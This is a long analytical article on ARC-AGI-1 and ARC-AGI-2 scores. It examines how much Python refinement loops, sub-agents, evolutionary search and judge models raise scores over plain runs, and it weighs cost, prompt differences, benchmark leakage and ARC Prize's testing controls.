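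The GPT-5.2 row leaves out 13 puzzles. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) gives the scores on all 120 as 53.33% without Python and 68.33% with it. The plain model's score works out to 64 puzzles with or without the missing 13, so it solved none of them. The model with Python got credit for 3.5 of them (a puzzle with two test inputs can count as half solved). If the plain model never returned an answer on those 13, for example because of a server error, it is fair to leave them out. If it answered wrongly, they should count, and the gain is 15 percentage points. Leaving them out makes little difference here, but it matters more in another comparison that Symbolica made with the same baseline.

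### Interleaved thinking and how models learn it

Chakravorty and colleagues credit the gains to interleaved thinking, in which a model calls tools while it reasons. They say this began with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025. Earlier models such as GPT-4o could call tools but did not reason at length, while o1 reasoned at length but did not call tools as it did so.

Models learn this through reinforcement learning with working tools. A model gets a problem and a place to run code, and makes many attempts. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to specify when to run a test or what to do after an error. The method needs some successes to start from, which is why it failed with Qwen3-14B.

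OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-120B to run Python in a notebook that keeps its state, and to work both with and without tools, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model can also mix reasoning with function calls. The experiment's conditions were therefore very close to those of its training. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes similar training for M2, the predecessor of M2.1. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, made tasks from real software repositories, partly by inserting bugs, and rewarded the model when its work passed automatic checks.

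This makes training in revision a plausible cause of the gains, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect because it included no model without such training. GPT-OSS-120B gained far more than MiniMax M2.1 from a similar starting score, but the starting scores are too uncertain to show whether its training suited the session better. MiniMax's score without Python amounts to fewer than four puzzles, which is within the noise.

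A later GPT-5.5 run on one puzzle shows how the model can use the Python session to test and correct its code. The puzzle shows coloured water and walls, and the model described the water as settling into crevices "under gravity" and spilling over walls. In its first simulation, the water oscillated because the rule for sideways flow was wrong. The model added tracing to find the fault, then fixed it by giving leftward flow priority over rightward flow. Without that priority, the simulation would never have stopped on the test grid either.

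A check against the examples would have shown only that the model's program was wrong. Running the simulation exposed a gap in the model's rule, which did not specify which way water goes when both sides are open. Chakravorty and colleagues leave open whether code mainly helps a model check its ideas or changes how it thinks. This run shows some of both, but a single chosen example cannot establish how often either happens.

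### A software fault that removed earlier reasoning

The team's first attempts with GPT-OSS-120B went badly. OpenAI had released the model with a new message format, Harmony, which separates the model's reasoning from its tool calls and its answers. Two popular programs for running open models, vLLM and SGLang, handled the format incorrectly, so companies that used them to offer the model had the same faults. Some tool calls were invalid, some requests crashed, and sometimes the model answered but its reasoning between calls was lost. Chakravorty and colleagues say that the model "seemed dumb" at first, but became "an interleaved thinking pro" after they corrected vLLM and ran the model on their own servers.

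The repair accidentally tested the value of retained reasoning, since the weights were the same before and after. But it didn't isolate that effect, because it also fixed the invalid calls and the crashes. A model that cannot reliably run code will do badly in a code loop whether or not it retains its reasoning.

MiniMax (2025) ran a cleaner version with M2, keeping the model's earlier reasoning in one condition and deleting it in the other.

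| Benchmark | Task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| GAIA | General assistant work | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| Tau² | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 |

Deleting the reasoning lowered scores on all four benchmarks, but only slightly on bug fixing, which is the closest to writing ARC programs. A likely reason is that the files keep much of the progress on a bug, and the model can reread them. A Python session also keeps the functions and variables the model has defined, so lost reasoning may explain only part of GPT-OSS-120B's poor start.

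MiniMax designed M2 to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so a transcript without that reasoning is unfamiliar to the model. Some of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

### Does Python expose more fluid intelligence?

Chakravorty and colleagues conclude from the higher scores that the Python session exposes additional fluid intelligence in the models, using psychologist Raymond Cattell's 1940s term for the ability to adapt to new problems, as distinct from accumulated knowledge. They argue that because the weights did not change, the models must already have had this ability, and text-only tests missed it.

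Because the weights are the same in both conditions, the higher score with a Python session cannot come from having seen more puzzles in training. Leaked answer grids would not give the code-running loop an advantage either, but leaked solution programs still could.

GPT-OSS-120B is unlikely to have seen most of these puzzles in training, because OpenAI gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2024, nine months before ARC-AGI-2 came out. A few of the puzzles are older than the benchmark. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* (2026), a set of training puzzles, 6 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles also appear in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. If GPT-OSS-120B had memorised programs for all six, they would account for at most 5 of its 20 points. MiniMax M2.1 and GPT-5.2 came out months after the puzzles went online, so their dates do not make leakage unlikely.

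Training on similar puzzles is harder to exclude for all three models, and comparing public with unpublished puzzles would not reveal it.

The prompt may also explain part of the gain. It describes the sorts of rules to expect, which is useful information on a benchmark meant to test adaptation to the unfamiliar. The comparison is fair on this point only if the plain model received the same description. If its prompt was barer, part of the gain comes from the description, and the plain score should be measured again with the same hints. Small changes to a plain prompt can have large effects. Moghe and Chin raised one model's ARC-AGI-1 score from 15.5% to 30% by asking it to write out its reasoning before the answer grid. That model had its built-in reasoning switched off, so the effect on GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5.2 would probably be much smaller.

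Even with identical prompts, "fluid intelligence" would overstate what some of the gain shows. If a model finds the right rule in text but misplaces one cell, it has already adapted to the puzzle, and Python only helps it apply the rule correctly. The gain is better evidence of fluid intelligence when a failed test leads the model to reject a wrong rule and think of a better one. The model's text-only reasoning on the puzzles it solved only with Python would show how common each case is.

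### What the extra money could have bought

The runs with Python cost two to six times as much as those without it. Perhaps the models would have scored as well without Python on the same budget.

For one way of spending the money, simply asking for more answers, it is possible to calculate a ceiling. Let *p* be the plain pass@2 score, and let the loop cost *k* times as much. The same budget then buys *k* pairs of plain answers. The chance that at least one pair contains a correct answer cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each pair, so

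score at equal cost ≤ *k* · *p*.

This assumes that someone always picks the correct answer when there is one. A plain model has no reliable way to do that, so its real score would be lower.

| Model | Cost ratio *k* | Ceiling for repeated plain answers | Score with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 | 12.5% | 26.38% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.8 | 17.7% | 10.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 | 100% | 73.36% |

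More answers at the same cost therefore cannot explain GPT-OSS-120B's result. This holds even if the plain run was unlucky, because a true plain score of 10% would raise the ceiling only to about 20%. For the other two models, the ceiling is too high to rule out this explanation.

The calculation doesn't cover longer reasoning. A plain model that thinks for twice as long on one answer may do better than one that answers twice, and there is no simple way to bound that gain. Cost is also a rough measure of how much a model reasons, because each call in a session includes a charge for rereading the growing transcript. The fairest test would give the plain model the same number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and measure how much of the gap remained.

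### Sub-agents and evolution on the same puzzles

Two companies published larger systems in the same month, both tested on the 120 public puzzles. Symbolica's system, Agentica, also gives the model a persistent Python session, but lets it create copies of itself, each with its own session. The model can give a copy one hypothesis to test or one example to analyse. It gets two attempts per puzzle and can create up to nine copies in each.

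Imbue used an evolutionary search instead. It begins with a program that returns the input grid unchanged. In each of up to 16 rounds, the software picks earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and prompts the model to improve them. The prompt includes the program's mistakes and a randomly chosen instruction, either to make a small change or to rethink the puzzle. A quarter of the time, the model receives three parent programs to combine. The search stops once two programs score well enough.

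| Loop | Model | Plain | Loop | Gain | Loop's cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentica | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 21.4 | $10.40 |
| Agentica | GPT-5.2 | 53.33% | 70.27% | 16.9 | $5.03 |
| Agentica | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 6.3 | $6.94 |
| Evolution | Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 21.9 | $2.67 |
| Evolution | Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 27.4 | $2.42 |
| Evolution | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 7.0 | $8.71 |

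Symbolica reports a 10-point gain for GPT-5.2 because it compares its system's score on all 120 puzzles with the plain model's score on 107. On the full set, the gain is 17 points, but this overstates the gain if the plain model failed to answer the other 13 for technical reasons.

The extra agents seem to add little. With GPT-5.2, Agentica scored 70.27%, against 68.33% for the single session of Chakravorty and colleagues, a difference of roughly two puzzles at about the same cost. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly worked alone, averaging only 1.4 agents per attempt including the first, and still gained 21 points. This fits the advice Chakravorty and colleagues gave in May 2026 to avoid elaborate harnesses, because a model with reasoning and tools can adjust its effort to the problem by itself.

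Unequal spending also matters most for Opus 4.5. Its plain run cost $1.37 per puzzle and had a thinking limit of 32,000 tokens, while Agentica spent more than seven times as much. Opus 4.6 scored 79% in its plain run, with a thinking limit of 120,000 tokens. It is a newer model, so the larger limit can't explain all of the improvement, but any loop will look better when compared with a plain run that had to stop thinking early.

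The strongest models gained less partly because they had fewer puzzles left to solve. Opus 4.5 gained 21 points and Opus 4.6 only 6, but each net gain equals about 30% of the puzzles that the plain model had missed. For Imbue's search, this share rises from 25% with Kimi K2.5 to 59% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference suggests that the quality of the model's proposals limits what the search can do, since a search that did most of the solving itself should recover about as large a share of a weak model's failures as of a strong one's. The comparison is imperfect because Kimi K2.5 and Gemini fail on different sets of puzzles.

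Imbue's results also show that models can gain 20 points or more without one long session. Each request starts from earlier programs and a record of their errors, so the software carries progress from one round to the next. Retaining the model's reasoning between rounds may still help.

Imbue found that fitting the examples was too weak a test of a program. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line that stops short of the edge, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for red lines fits all the examples but fails the test. Imbue therefore based only 90% of a program's score on the examples. Another 7% comes from a reasoning model that sees the test inputs, but not their answers, and judges whether the program will work on them. The last 3% rewards simple code with few hard-coded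 numbers or colours. Because a language model does part of the checking, that part should be credited to the model as much as to the loop.

Imbue also tried evolving rules written only in English, as Berman had done, but this cost much more than using Python and brought no significant improvement.

Plain models have since outscored most of these loops. ARC Prize's *Results* lists official ARC-AGI-2 scores of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

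### DeepSeek with its reasoning switched off

Moghe and Chin's study is the most informative about where a gain comes from, because they broke a loop into parts and measured several of them. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They switched off the mode that lets the model reason at length before answering, and they did no ARC-specific training.

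The first loop, the pipeline, has two stages. Five "explorers", all copies of DeepSeek, read the examples and write notes on possible patterns. Five "definers" then read all the notes, and each writes a Python program. If a program fits at least half of the examples but not all, its definer can revise it once. The software ranks the programs by how many examples they fit, merges those that give the same test output, and submits the top two answers.

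The second loop, the orchestrator, lets a definer request new explorers when its idea isn't working and pass them the ideas that have failed. Each definer can do this up to three times.

| Method | Score | Change | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer grid only | 15.50% | | $0.002 |
| Written reasoning, then the grid | 30.00% | +14.50 | $0.004 |
| Pipeline, one of its programs at random | 46.40% | +16.40 | |
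| Pipeline, its top-ranked program | 54.75% | +8.35 | |
| Pipeline, two answers | 57.50% | +2.75 | $0.25 |
| Orchestrator, two answers | 67.25% | +9.75 | $0.62 |

For the third row, Moghe and Chin calculated how often a randomly chosen program from the pipeline would be right, which removes the benefit of ranking programs against the examples. Ranking adds about 8 points. The other 16 points come from the rest of the pipeline, which consists of the explorers' notes, a private scratchpad, the switch from grids to code, and the single revision. Choosing among finished programs, which contributed so much in Greenblatt's loop, therefore explains less than a third of the pipeline's gain over written reasoning.

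When Moghe and Chin removed the definers' scratchpad, where DeepSeek can think before it writes code, the score fell by 5.75 points and the cost by about a third. Removing the revision lowered the score by only 0.75 points, which could be chance. Greenblatt's revisions had added 13 points, but GPT-4o wrote thousands of them per puzzle, after a much larger search. Moghe and Chin did not test definers that write answer grids directly, so the contribution of running code is still unknown.

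The orchestrator's extra 10 points are some evidence that revision did so little because a definer that starts from a wrong idea can keep repairing its program without replacing the idea. In one puzzle, the solver has to draw a border around nested coloured shapes and work out how thick to make it. All five of the pipeline's definers used a formula based on the gap between shapes and the difference between colour numbers. The formula fits all five examples but makes the border one cell too thick on the test. The correct thickness depends on whether the innermost shape is a square.

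Four of the orchestrator's five definers settled on the same wrong formula. The fifth questioned the formula and had new explorers examine the shape of the inner region, and they found the correct rule. The software then merged the four identical wrong answers into one, which left the second submission free for the right answer. The verifier could not have told the two rules apart because both passed every example, so the correct answer depended on DeepSeek looking for alternatives to a formula that already fit.

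In 31 of the 45 puzzles that the orchestrator solved and the pipeline did not, the winning definer had called for new explorers. That fits Moghe and Chin's account, but they did not run the orchestrator without this option, so the longer run alone might explain some of those solutions.

Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, showed the same pattern as DeepSeek. On 99 of the puzzles, it scored 17% with a bare grid, 28% with written reasoning, 48% with the pipeline and 55% with the orchestrator.

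Two features of the design weaken the case that the loops brought out an ability DeepSeek already had. First, the experimenters turned off DeepSeek's reasoning mode, so it cannot think at length before answering, and the explorers and scratchpads give it other places to do so. Part of the 52-point gain over the bare baseline may therefore make up for the loss of that mode. Second, the pipeline costs about 60 times as much as one answer with written reasoning. A natural comparison would be a vote among 60 such answers. Without it, more computation could still explain much of the gain.

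Leakage is a greater worry here than in the GPT-OSS-120B experiment, because the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles had been online for years before DeepSeek V3.2 existed. Moghe and Chin argue that any leak affects all their methods equally, so the differences between methods remain meaningful, though leaks of memorised solution programs would be an exception. They suggest repeating the study on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are newer.

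Developers can also easily tune a harness to published puzzles, even if none of the puzzles leaked into the model's training data. ARC Prize warns developers against repeatedly adjusting a method based on its score on the evaluation puzzles. Moghe and Chin chose their main settings, such as the number of explorers, using results on the same 400 puzzles they report. They acknowledge this and note that similar settings scored within a few points, so the effect is probably small compared with the 27-point gain over written reasoning. Imbue submitted its method for an independent check on the semi-private set, but ARC Prize had paused evaluation of new community entries.

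## Loop gains on puzzles that were never published

In early 2026, Chakravorty and colleagues, Symbolica and Imbue all reported ARC-AGI-2 gains on public puzzles, which anyone can download. Developers score themselves on these puzzles, while ARC Prize runs the tests on the semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Greenblatt's and Berman's 2024 loops kept their gains of about 40 points on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The clearest case for ARC-AGI-2 is a loop from Poetiq, a small AI company. ARC Prize (2025) found that it raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the semi-private set from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

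The 23-point gain is about 28 more puzzles solved out of 120, far more than chance would produce. That is a third of the puzzles that plain Gemini 3 Pro missed, close to the 30% of missed puzzles that Symbolica's system solved with Claude Opus 4.5 on the public set. So a large gain doesn't require the puzzles to have been published.

### How Poetiq's loop works

Poetiq's loop is simpler than the evolutionary searches. The settings Poetiq (2025) published and the voting code Hale (2025) committed show its main steps.

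1. The software starts one, two or eight solvers at the same time. They share a model and a prompt but use different random seeds, and the software shuffles the order of the examples.
2. Each solver prompts Gemini 3 Pro for a program, which the software runs on the examples.
3. If the program fails, the solver prompts Gemini again with feedback and up to five earlier programs, ordered from worse to better. It can do this for up to ten rounds.
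4. The software groups the finished programs by their output on the test input. Groups with at least one program that fits every example come first, and the largest of these leads.
5. The top answers from different groups become the submissions.

Programs that failed an example also get a vote if their test output matches that of a program that passed. Suppose six of eight solvers find programs that fit the examples. Three of these programs give test answer A, two give B and one gives C. The other two solvers' programs fail an example but also give C. If only the passing programs counted, the loop would submit A and B. With the extra votes, C has three and B has two, so the loop submits A and C. Counting these votes makes sense if a program can be based on the right idea but have a bug that shows up in only one example.

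Eight solvers with ten rounds each can write up to 80 programs per puzzle. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the system makes fewer than two model requests per puzzle on average, because it stops once it has a satisfactory solution. That average can hardly apply to the $31 runs, since the same money would have bought about 38 plain runs, but it may apply to the version with one solver.

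The loop had 38 times the budget, so more computation could explain much of the gain. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for much longer, offers a rough comparison. ARC Prize found that Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens on one puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96. TechTalks reports that Deep Think scored 45% on the semi-private set, at $77.16 per puzzle. Longer reasoning therefore raised the score by 14 points, while the loop raised it by 23 for less than half the money. This suggests that testing programs on the examples helped in a way that extra reasoning alone did not, though Deep Think uses Google's own methods, which may include some checking.

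Poetiq reported a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. ARC Prize cites this as the company's own figure. Without the loop, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% in the official test, so a loop score near 54% would mean a gain of about 16 points.

### The gain on public and semi-private puzzles

For Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop, the gain on the semi-private set is

*G*(semi-private) = 54 − 31 = 23 points.

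The public side is less certain. AIgazine's *Poetiq Scores 54% on ARC-AGI-2, Beats Alphabet's Gemini 3 Deep Think* puts the loop's public score at 61%. But it describes a system that combines Gemini 3 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which may not be the one that ARC Prize tested. Gemini 3 Pro's plain score on the public puzzles is missing altogether, so *D*, the difference between the two gains, has no value here. If the 61% is the right figure, then

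*D* = (61 − *P*(public)) − 23 = 38 − *P*(public).

A plain public score of 31%, the same as on the semi-private set, would make *D* +7, roughly one standard error from zero.

GPT-5.2 allows a fuller comparison because it has plain scores on both the public and the semi-private puzzles. Symbolica reports 53.33% on the public puzzles, and the official semi-private score is 52.9%. The loop scores come from a different system, which *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes. Johan Land, an independent researcher, combined GPT-5.2 with two other models, both of which have lower official plain scores.

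| Loop and plain baseline | Plain, public | Loop, public | Plain, semi-private | Loop, semi-private | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | missing | 61% (uncertain) | 31% | 54% | unknown |
| Land's search, GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 76.1% | 52.9% | 72.9% | +2.8 |
| Poetiq, GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 75% | 52.9% | missing | unknown |
| Imbue's evolution, Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 33.6% | missing | unknown |

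The 75% comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, which reproduces a chart by Poetiq.

Land's search gained 22.8 points on the public puzzles and 20.0 on the semi-private ones. The difference of 2.8 has a standard error of about 5, so it could easily be chance. The comparison is also valid only if both plain runs of GPT-5.2 used comparable reasoning settings. Even if the whole difference came from leaked programs or tuning, nearly nine tenths of the gain on the public puzzles would remain.

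### A gain without the code loop

Land's search produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. For eight, a model reads the grids as text and reasons about them. For ten, it sees a picture of the puzzle, drawn slightly imprecisely because exact pictures gave worse results. For the other eleven, it writes a program, runs it and revises it. If the first eight candidates mostly agree, the system stops there to save money.

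Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads all the candidates' answers and the reasoning behind them, including code and error messages, and picks the two answers it rates most likely to be right. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two answers with the most points become the submissions. The judges can assess whether a rule makes sense on the test input, whereas a verifier can only check the rule against the examples.

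This helped on a puzzle that involves stamping a pattern at marked places. Twelve candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another. Only one candidate was right, so a majority vote would have missed the correct answer. The judges saw that the candidates agreed on the stamping rule but differed over what happens at the edge of the grid, so they used the two submissions to cover two possibilities.

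But the judges account for only a small part of the gain. The system solved 128 of the 167 test inputs in the 120 public puzzles. Land found that the judges' choices solved 7 more test inputs than submitting the two most common answers would have, and that letting the judges construct a new answer solved 1 more. A plain vote would therefore have solved 120, or 72%. Most of the improvement over plain GPT-5.2 must come from having many varied candidates. At least one candidate was right on 144 test inputs, so better selection could have solved more.

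The code candidates were the most useful group. On the 130 test inputs for which the system produced all 29 candidates, they solved 18 that the text candidates missed, and the reverse happened on 7. The code group had a small advantage because it got eleven tries per input and the text group got eight.

In the semi-private test, however, the models could not revise their code, because OpenAI's zero-data-retention mode, in which the company does not store requests, disabled tool calls. The models wrote each code candidate in one go, and the software ran it without showing them the result. The score was still only 3 points lower than in the public run. OpenAI's service was also unstable during the test, and many requests failed, so some of that drop may be unrelated to code.

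The 20-point gain on the semi-private set thus came from generating many candidates and selecting carefully among them. No model revised code after seeing it run, which weakens the case that trained revision was necessary for a gain of that size. Poetiq's result is different because its own software runs the programs and puts the feedback into the next prompt. The model needs no tools for that, and data-retention rules don't interfere.

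Land also found in development that refining candidates over several rounds made results worse, because the candidates became too similar. Poetiq's loop refines its programs too, yet it gained 23 points, possibly because its eight separate solvers preserve some variety even if each stays close to its first idea. The two systems also use different models and prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison which approach is better.

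### Tuning by the designer and exposure of the model

Like Moghe and Chin, Land chose the main settings using the public puzzles, which can inflate the public score even without a leak. Land did not see the semi-private puzzles.

Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions of a loop, and a version's score varies by about 2 points from run to run. The best of the ten will on average score 3 points above the true level. If the developer keeps that version and reports its score, the score will on average fall by 3 points on new puzzles, which is about the size of Land's drop.

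Tuning to particular public puzzles raises *D*, as do leaked solution programs. An unpublished set removes both, so the comparison can't show which was present.

Designers can also tune a loop to ARC puzzles in general, and this tuning carries over to the unseen puzzles in the semi-private set. Land tried nine ways of writing the grids as text and found that a poor choice lowered performance by around 10%. As with Greenblatt's text grids, part of the gain may come from such tuning rather than from the loop. ARC Prize described the 2025 refinement harnesses as domain-specific.

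Land's search also scored 94.5% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Land calls this a fully blind evaluation because ARC-AGI-1 played no part in the design. The scored puzzles were new to Land, but the type of puzzle was familiar, because Land had used the ARC-AGI-2 training set, which Chollet and colleagues say includes 400 training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Regardless of what Land did, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 could also have learned from the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which were released years before the models.

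Poetiq's timeline is also weak evidence that the company did not tune its loop to Gemini 3's particular weaknesses. The voting code dates from 30 October 2025, three weeks before Poetiq announced its Gemini 3 results, and TechTalks reports that Poetiq added the model within hours of its release. That left little time for such tuning, although Poetiq had plenty of time to fit the method to ARC.

### Why scores drop on the semi-private puzzles

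Poetiq has pointed out that many plain models score lower on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 than on the public ones. The Decoder reads such a drop as a sign that the models had seen public puzzles in training (contamination), which is plausible for puzzles that have been online since 2019. But ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public puzzles as easier, so a model that had never seen them should also score lower on the semi-private ones.

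If nothing has leaked and the odds of solving a public puzzle are twice those of solving a semi-private one, how far a model's score should drop between the two sets depends on how high the score is.

| Semi-private score | Public score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 50% | 17 |
| 80% | 89% | 9 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

A 9-point drop would be normal for the second model and suspicious for the third. Separating leakage from difficulty requires a comparison system that can't have seen the puzzles and scores about as well as the model in question. The 2020 program search, which had no training data, lost more than half its score, while Greenblatt's loop lost nothing. These results are too far apart to show how large a drop difficulty alone should cause.

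ARC-AGI-2 is a better test for contamination because its sets are about equally hard for people. For both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the public and semi-private scores were within half a point of each other. If leaked answer grids had helped either model much, its public score should have been clearly higher than its semi-private score.

The difference is larger for a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Imbue reports its plain public score as 88.1%. The highest official score at the time was 84.6%, by an updated Deep Think, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have scored at least 3.5 points lower on the semi-private set. With 120 puzzles in each set, a 3.5-point drop could be luck. We would need its exact semi-private score to know whether the drop was too large for luck to explain.

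### ARC Prize's controls against leakage

ARC Prize bars companies from keeping the puzzles and gives models no tools by default. It also turns off web search, because a search query could leak a semi-private puzzle onto the web. If it enables a tool for a test, it must say so in that test's published settings.

Loops built by outside developers need further checks, since the loop itself could copy the puzzles. The developer has to publish the full code. ARC Prize reads the code to check that it doesn't store sensitive data or contact unknown services, then runs it on the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize rarely accepts a loop that sends puzzles to a company it doesn't trust. It also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, or about $83 for each of 120 puzzles. Both Poetiq's and Land's systems were within that limit.

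Finally, ARC Prize requires a submitted loop's public and semi-private scores to be within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1 and within 3 points on ARC-AGI-2. A loop that memorised public puzzles, or whose designer fitted it too closely to them, should fail this test.

Three points is a strict limit for sets of 120 puzzles. If a loop's true score is 75% on both sets and the puzzles behave like random samples, the difference between its two measured scores has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The scores would then differ by more than three points over half the time, even though the loop is equally good at both sets. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces the problem, but the puzzles that are hard for people aren't always the ones that are hard for models.

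Land's two scores differ by 3.2 points, and Poetiq's differ by 7 if the 61% score belongs to the same system. ARC Prize verified both results, so it either had a looser rule then or applies this one with some discretion.

The agreement rule can miss leaks that affect both sets, so ARC Prize also tracks how the difference between the scores changes over time. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the puzzles in either set without help. If it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the public puzzles, it scores 68% on the public set and 60% on the semi-private set, and the 8-point difference reveals the problem. If a fifth of the semi-private answers later leak as well, it scores 68% on both sets and passes the agreement test, although its scores are now less trustworthy. A narrowing difference can therefore be a sign that the semi-private set has leaked, or that developers have fitted their systems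 to it.

A small difference can also have innocent causes. Companies may have filtered the public puzzles out of their training data, or the scores may be approaching 100%. Ten of the model releases that ARC Prize lists between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Their public scores can be at most 1.5 points higher, so a small difference there is no evidence for or against leakage.

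As its other defence, ARC Prize aims to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so that the most important comparisons use new puzzles before the old ones have been sent to too many companies' servers.

### Plain models overtake the loops

At the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best plain score on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, 54.2%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's loop. By November GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, and ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2%. Cheaper and smaller models have also passed earlier results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% in October, above the 72.9% that Land's search reached with 29 candidates and three judges. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4%, more than plain Gemini 3 Pro had a year earlier.

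As on ARC-AGI-1, a high score evidently doesn't require an outside loop. But Gemini 3 Pro may not already have had the ability that Poetiq's loop seemed to bring out. The later models have different weights, so their scores can't show what an older model could have done with more time or a better prompt.

Loops may still be useful. GPT-6.2 is already within 4.2 points of the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2, so no loop could add another 23 points there.

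In December 2025, ARC Prize expected companies to build refinement methods into their own systems, behind the interface that customers use. Some of later models' progress may therefore come from loops that outsiders can no longer see.

Leakage of the semi-private set is a less likely explanation for scores this high, though the risk of leakage has grown. ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-2 scores for 38 model releases between 9 June and 20 November 2026, and most of those tests involved sending the puzzles to an outside company. But the best offline competition entry scored 91.25% in December on the private set, which never leaves ARC Prize's control. A score above 90% is therefore possible without leaked puzzles, though it may require training on many similar ones.

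## Gemini 3's colour names and training on ARC-like puzzles

AI companies rarely publish what their models were trained on, so evidence that a model was trained on ARC-like puzzles is mostly indirect. The best-known evidence comes from ARC Prize's tests of Gemini 3 in late 2025. The prompt contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses those colours for 3 and 6.

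Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green. In the usual colour codes for computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. A model that knew ARC's ten colours but not which digit each stood for would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly. Gemini almost certainly recognised the format and knew the colour scheme. ARC Prize takes this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

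But a model could learn the colour scheme from one web page, such as the code that draws the grids or a blog post that discusses a puzzle's colours. So the remark doesn't show that Gemini had memorised any test answers, or even that it had trained on solved puzzles. ARC Prize cannot tell how many points the exposure added, or whether companies intended it.

### Practising on millions of generated puzzles

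A company could prepare a model for ARC without the hidden puzzles by using the method from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, in which a model repeatedly generates puzzles, solves them and trains on the reasoning behind verified solutions. Verification is easy because ARC answers are either right or wrong. For example, if each new puzzle comes with a program for its rule, running the program gives the correct answer. SOAR uses a similar method on a small scale, training a model on its own search attempts. ARC Prize thinks that after practising on millions of such puzzles, a model would hardly need to adapt to anything new during the test.

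Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't do much to prevent this, because a model can practise the same rules on generated puzzles. Suppose, to simplify, that each test puzzle and each generated puzzle uses a rule picked at random from the same pool of 10,000. After *n* practice puzzles, the chance that a model has practised the rule of a new test puzzle is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Practice puzzles | Chance of having practised the rule |
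|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A model is as likely to have learned the rule behind a hidden puzzle as the rule behind a public one. Keeping a puzzle secret stops the model from memorising its grid, but the model can still learn the rule from similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 is harder to cover because its puzzles combine rules. If each puzzle used an ordered pair of rules from the pool, there would be 100 million possible pairs, and 100,000 practice puzzles would cover only 0.1% of them. But a model that had learned the individual rules and how to combine them would not need to have seen that exact pair before. No real list of ARC rules exists, so these figures only illustrate the argument.

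Having ARC puzzles in the training text does not seem to be enough for a model to score well. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, base models, which answer without a reasoning stage, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although the public puzzles had been online for more than six years. High scores apparently also require reasoning during the test. This doesn't rule out that reasoning models practised on ARC-like puzzles, because such practice would take place while developers train a model to reason.

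Developers can also learn about hidden puzzles from their systems' scores, by keeping the changes that raise them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that ARC's designers were concerned that about 10,000 scored attempts over four years had led to overfitting on ARC-AGI-1. Selecting changes this way affects a system's design rather than its training data, but it can also raise scores on hidden puzzles without a leak.

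### NVARC's 103,000 synthetic puzzles

A small model trained on synthetic puzzles beat every other entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chipmaker NVIDIA entered it under the team name NVARC, and it scored 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. NVARC released 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones (altered copies of puzzles).

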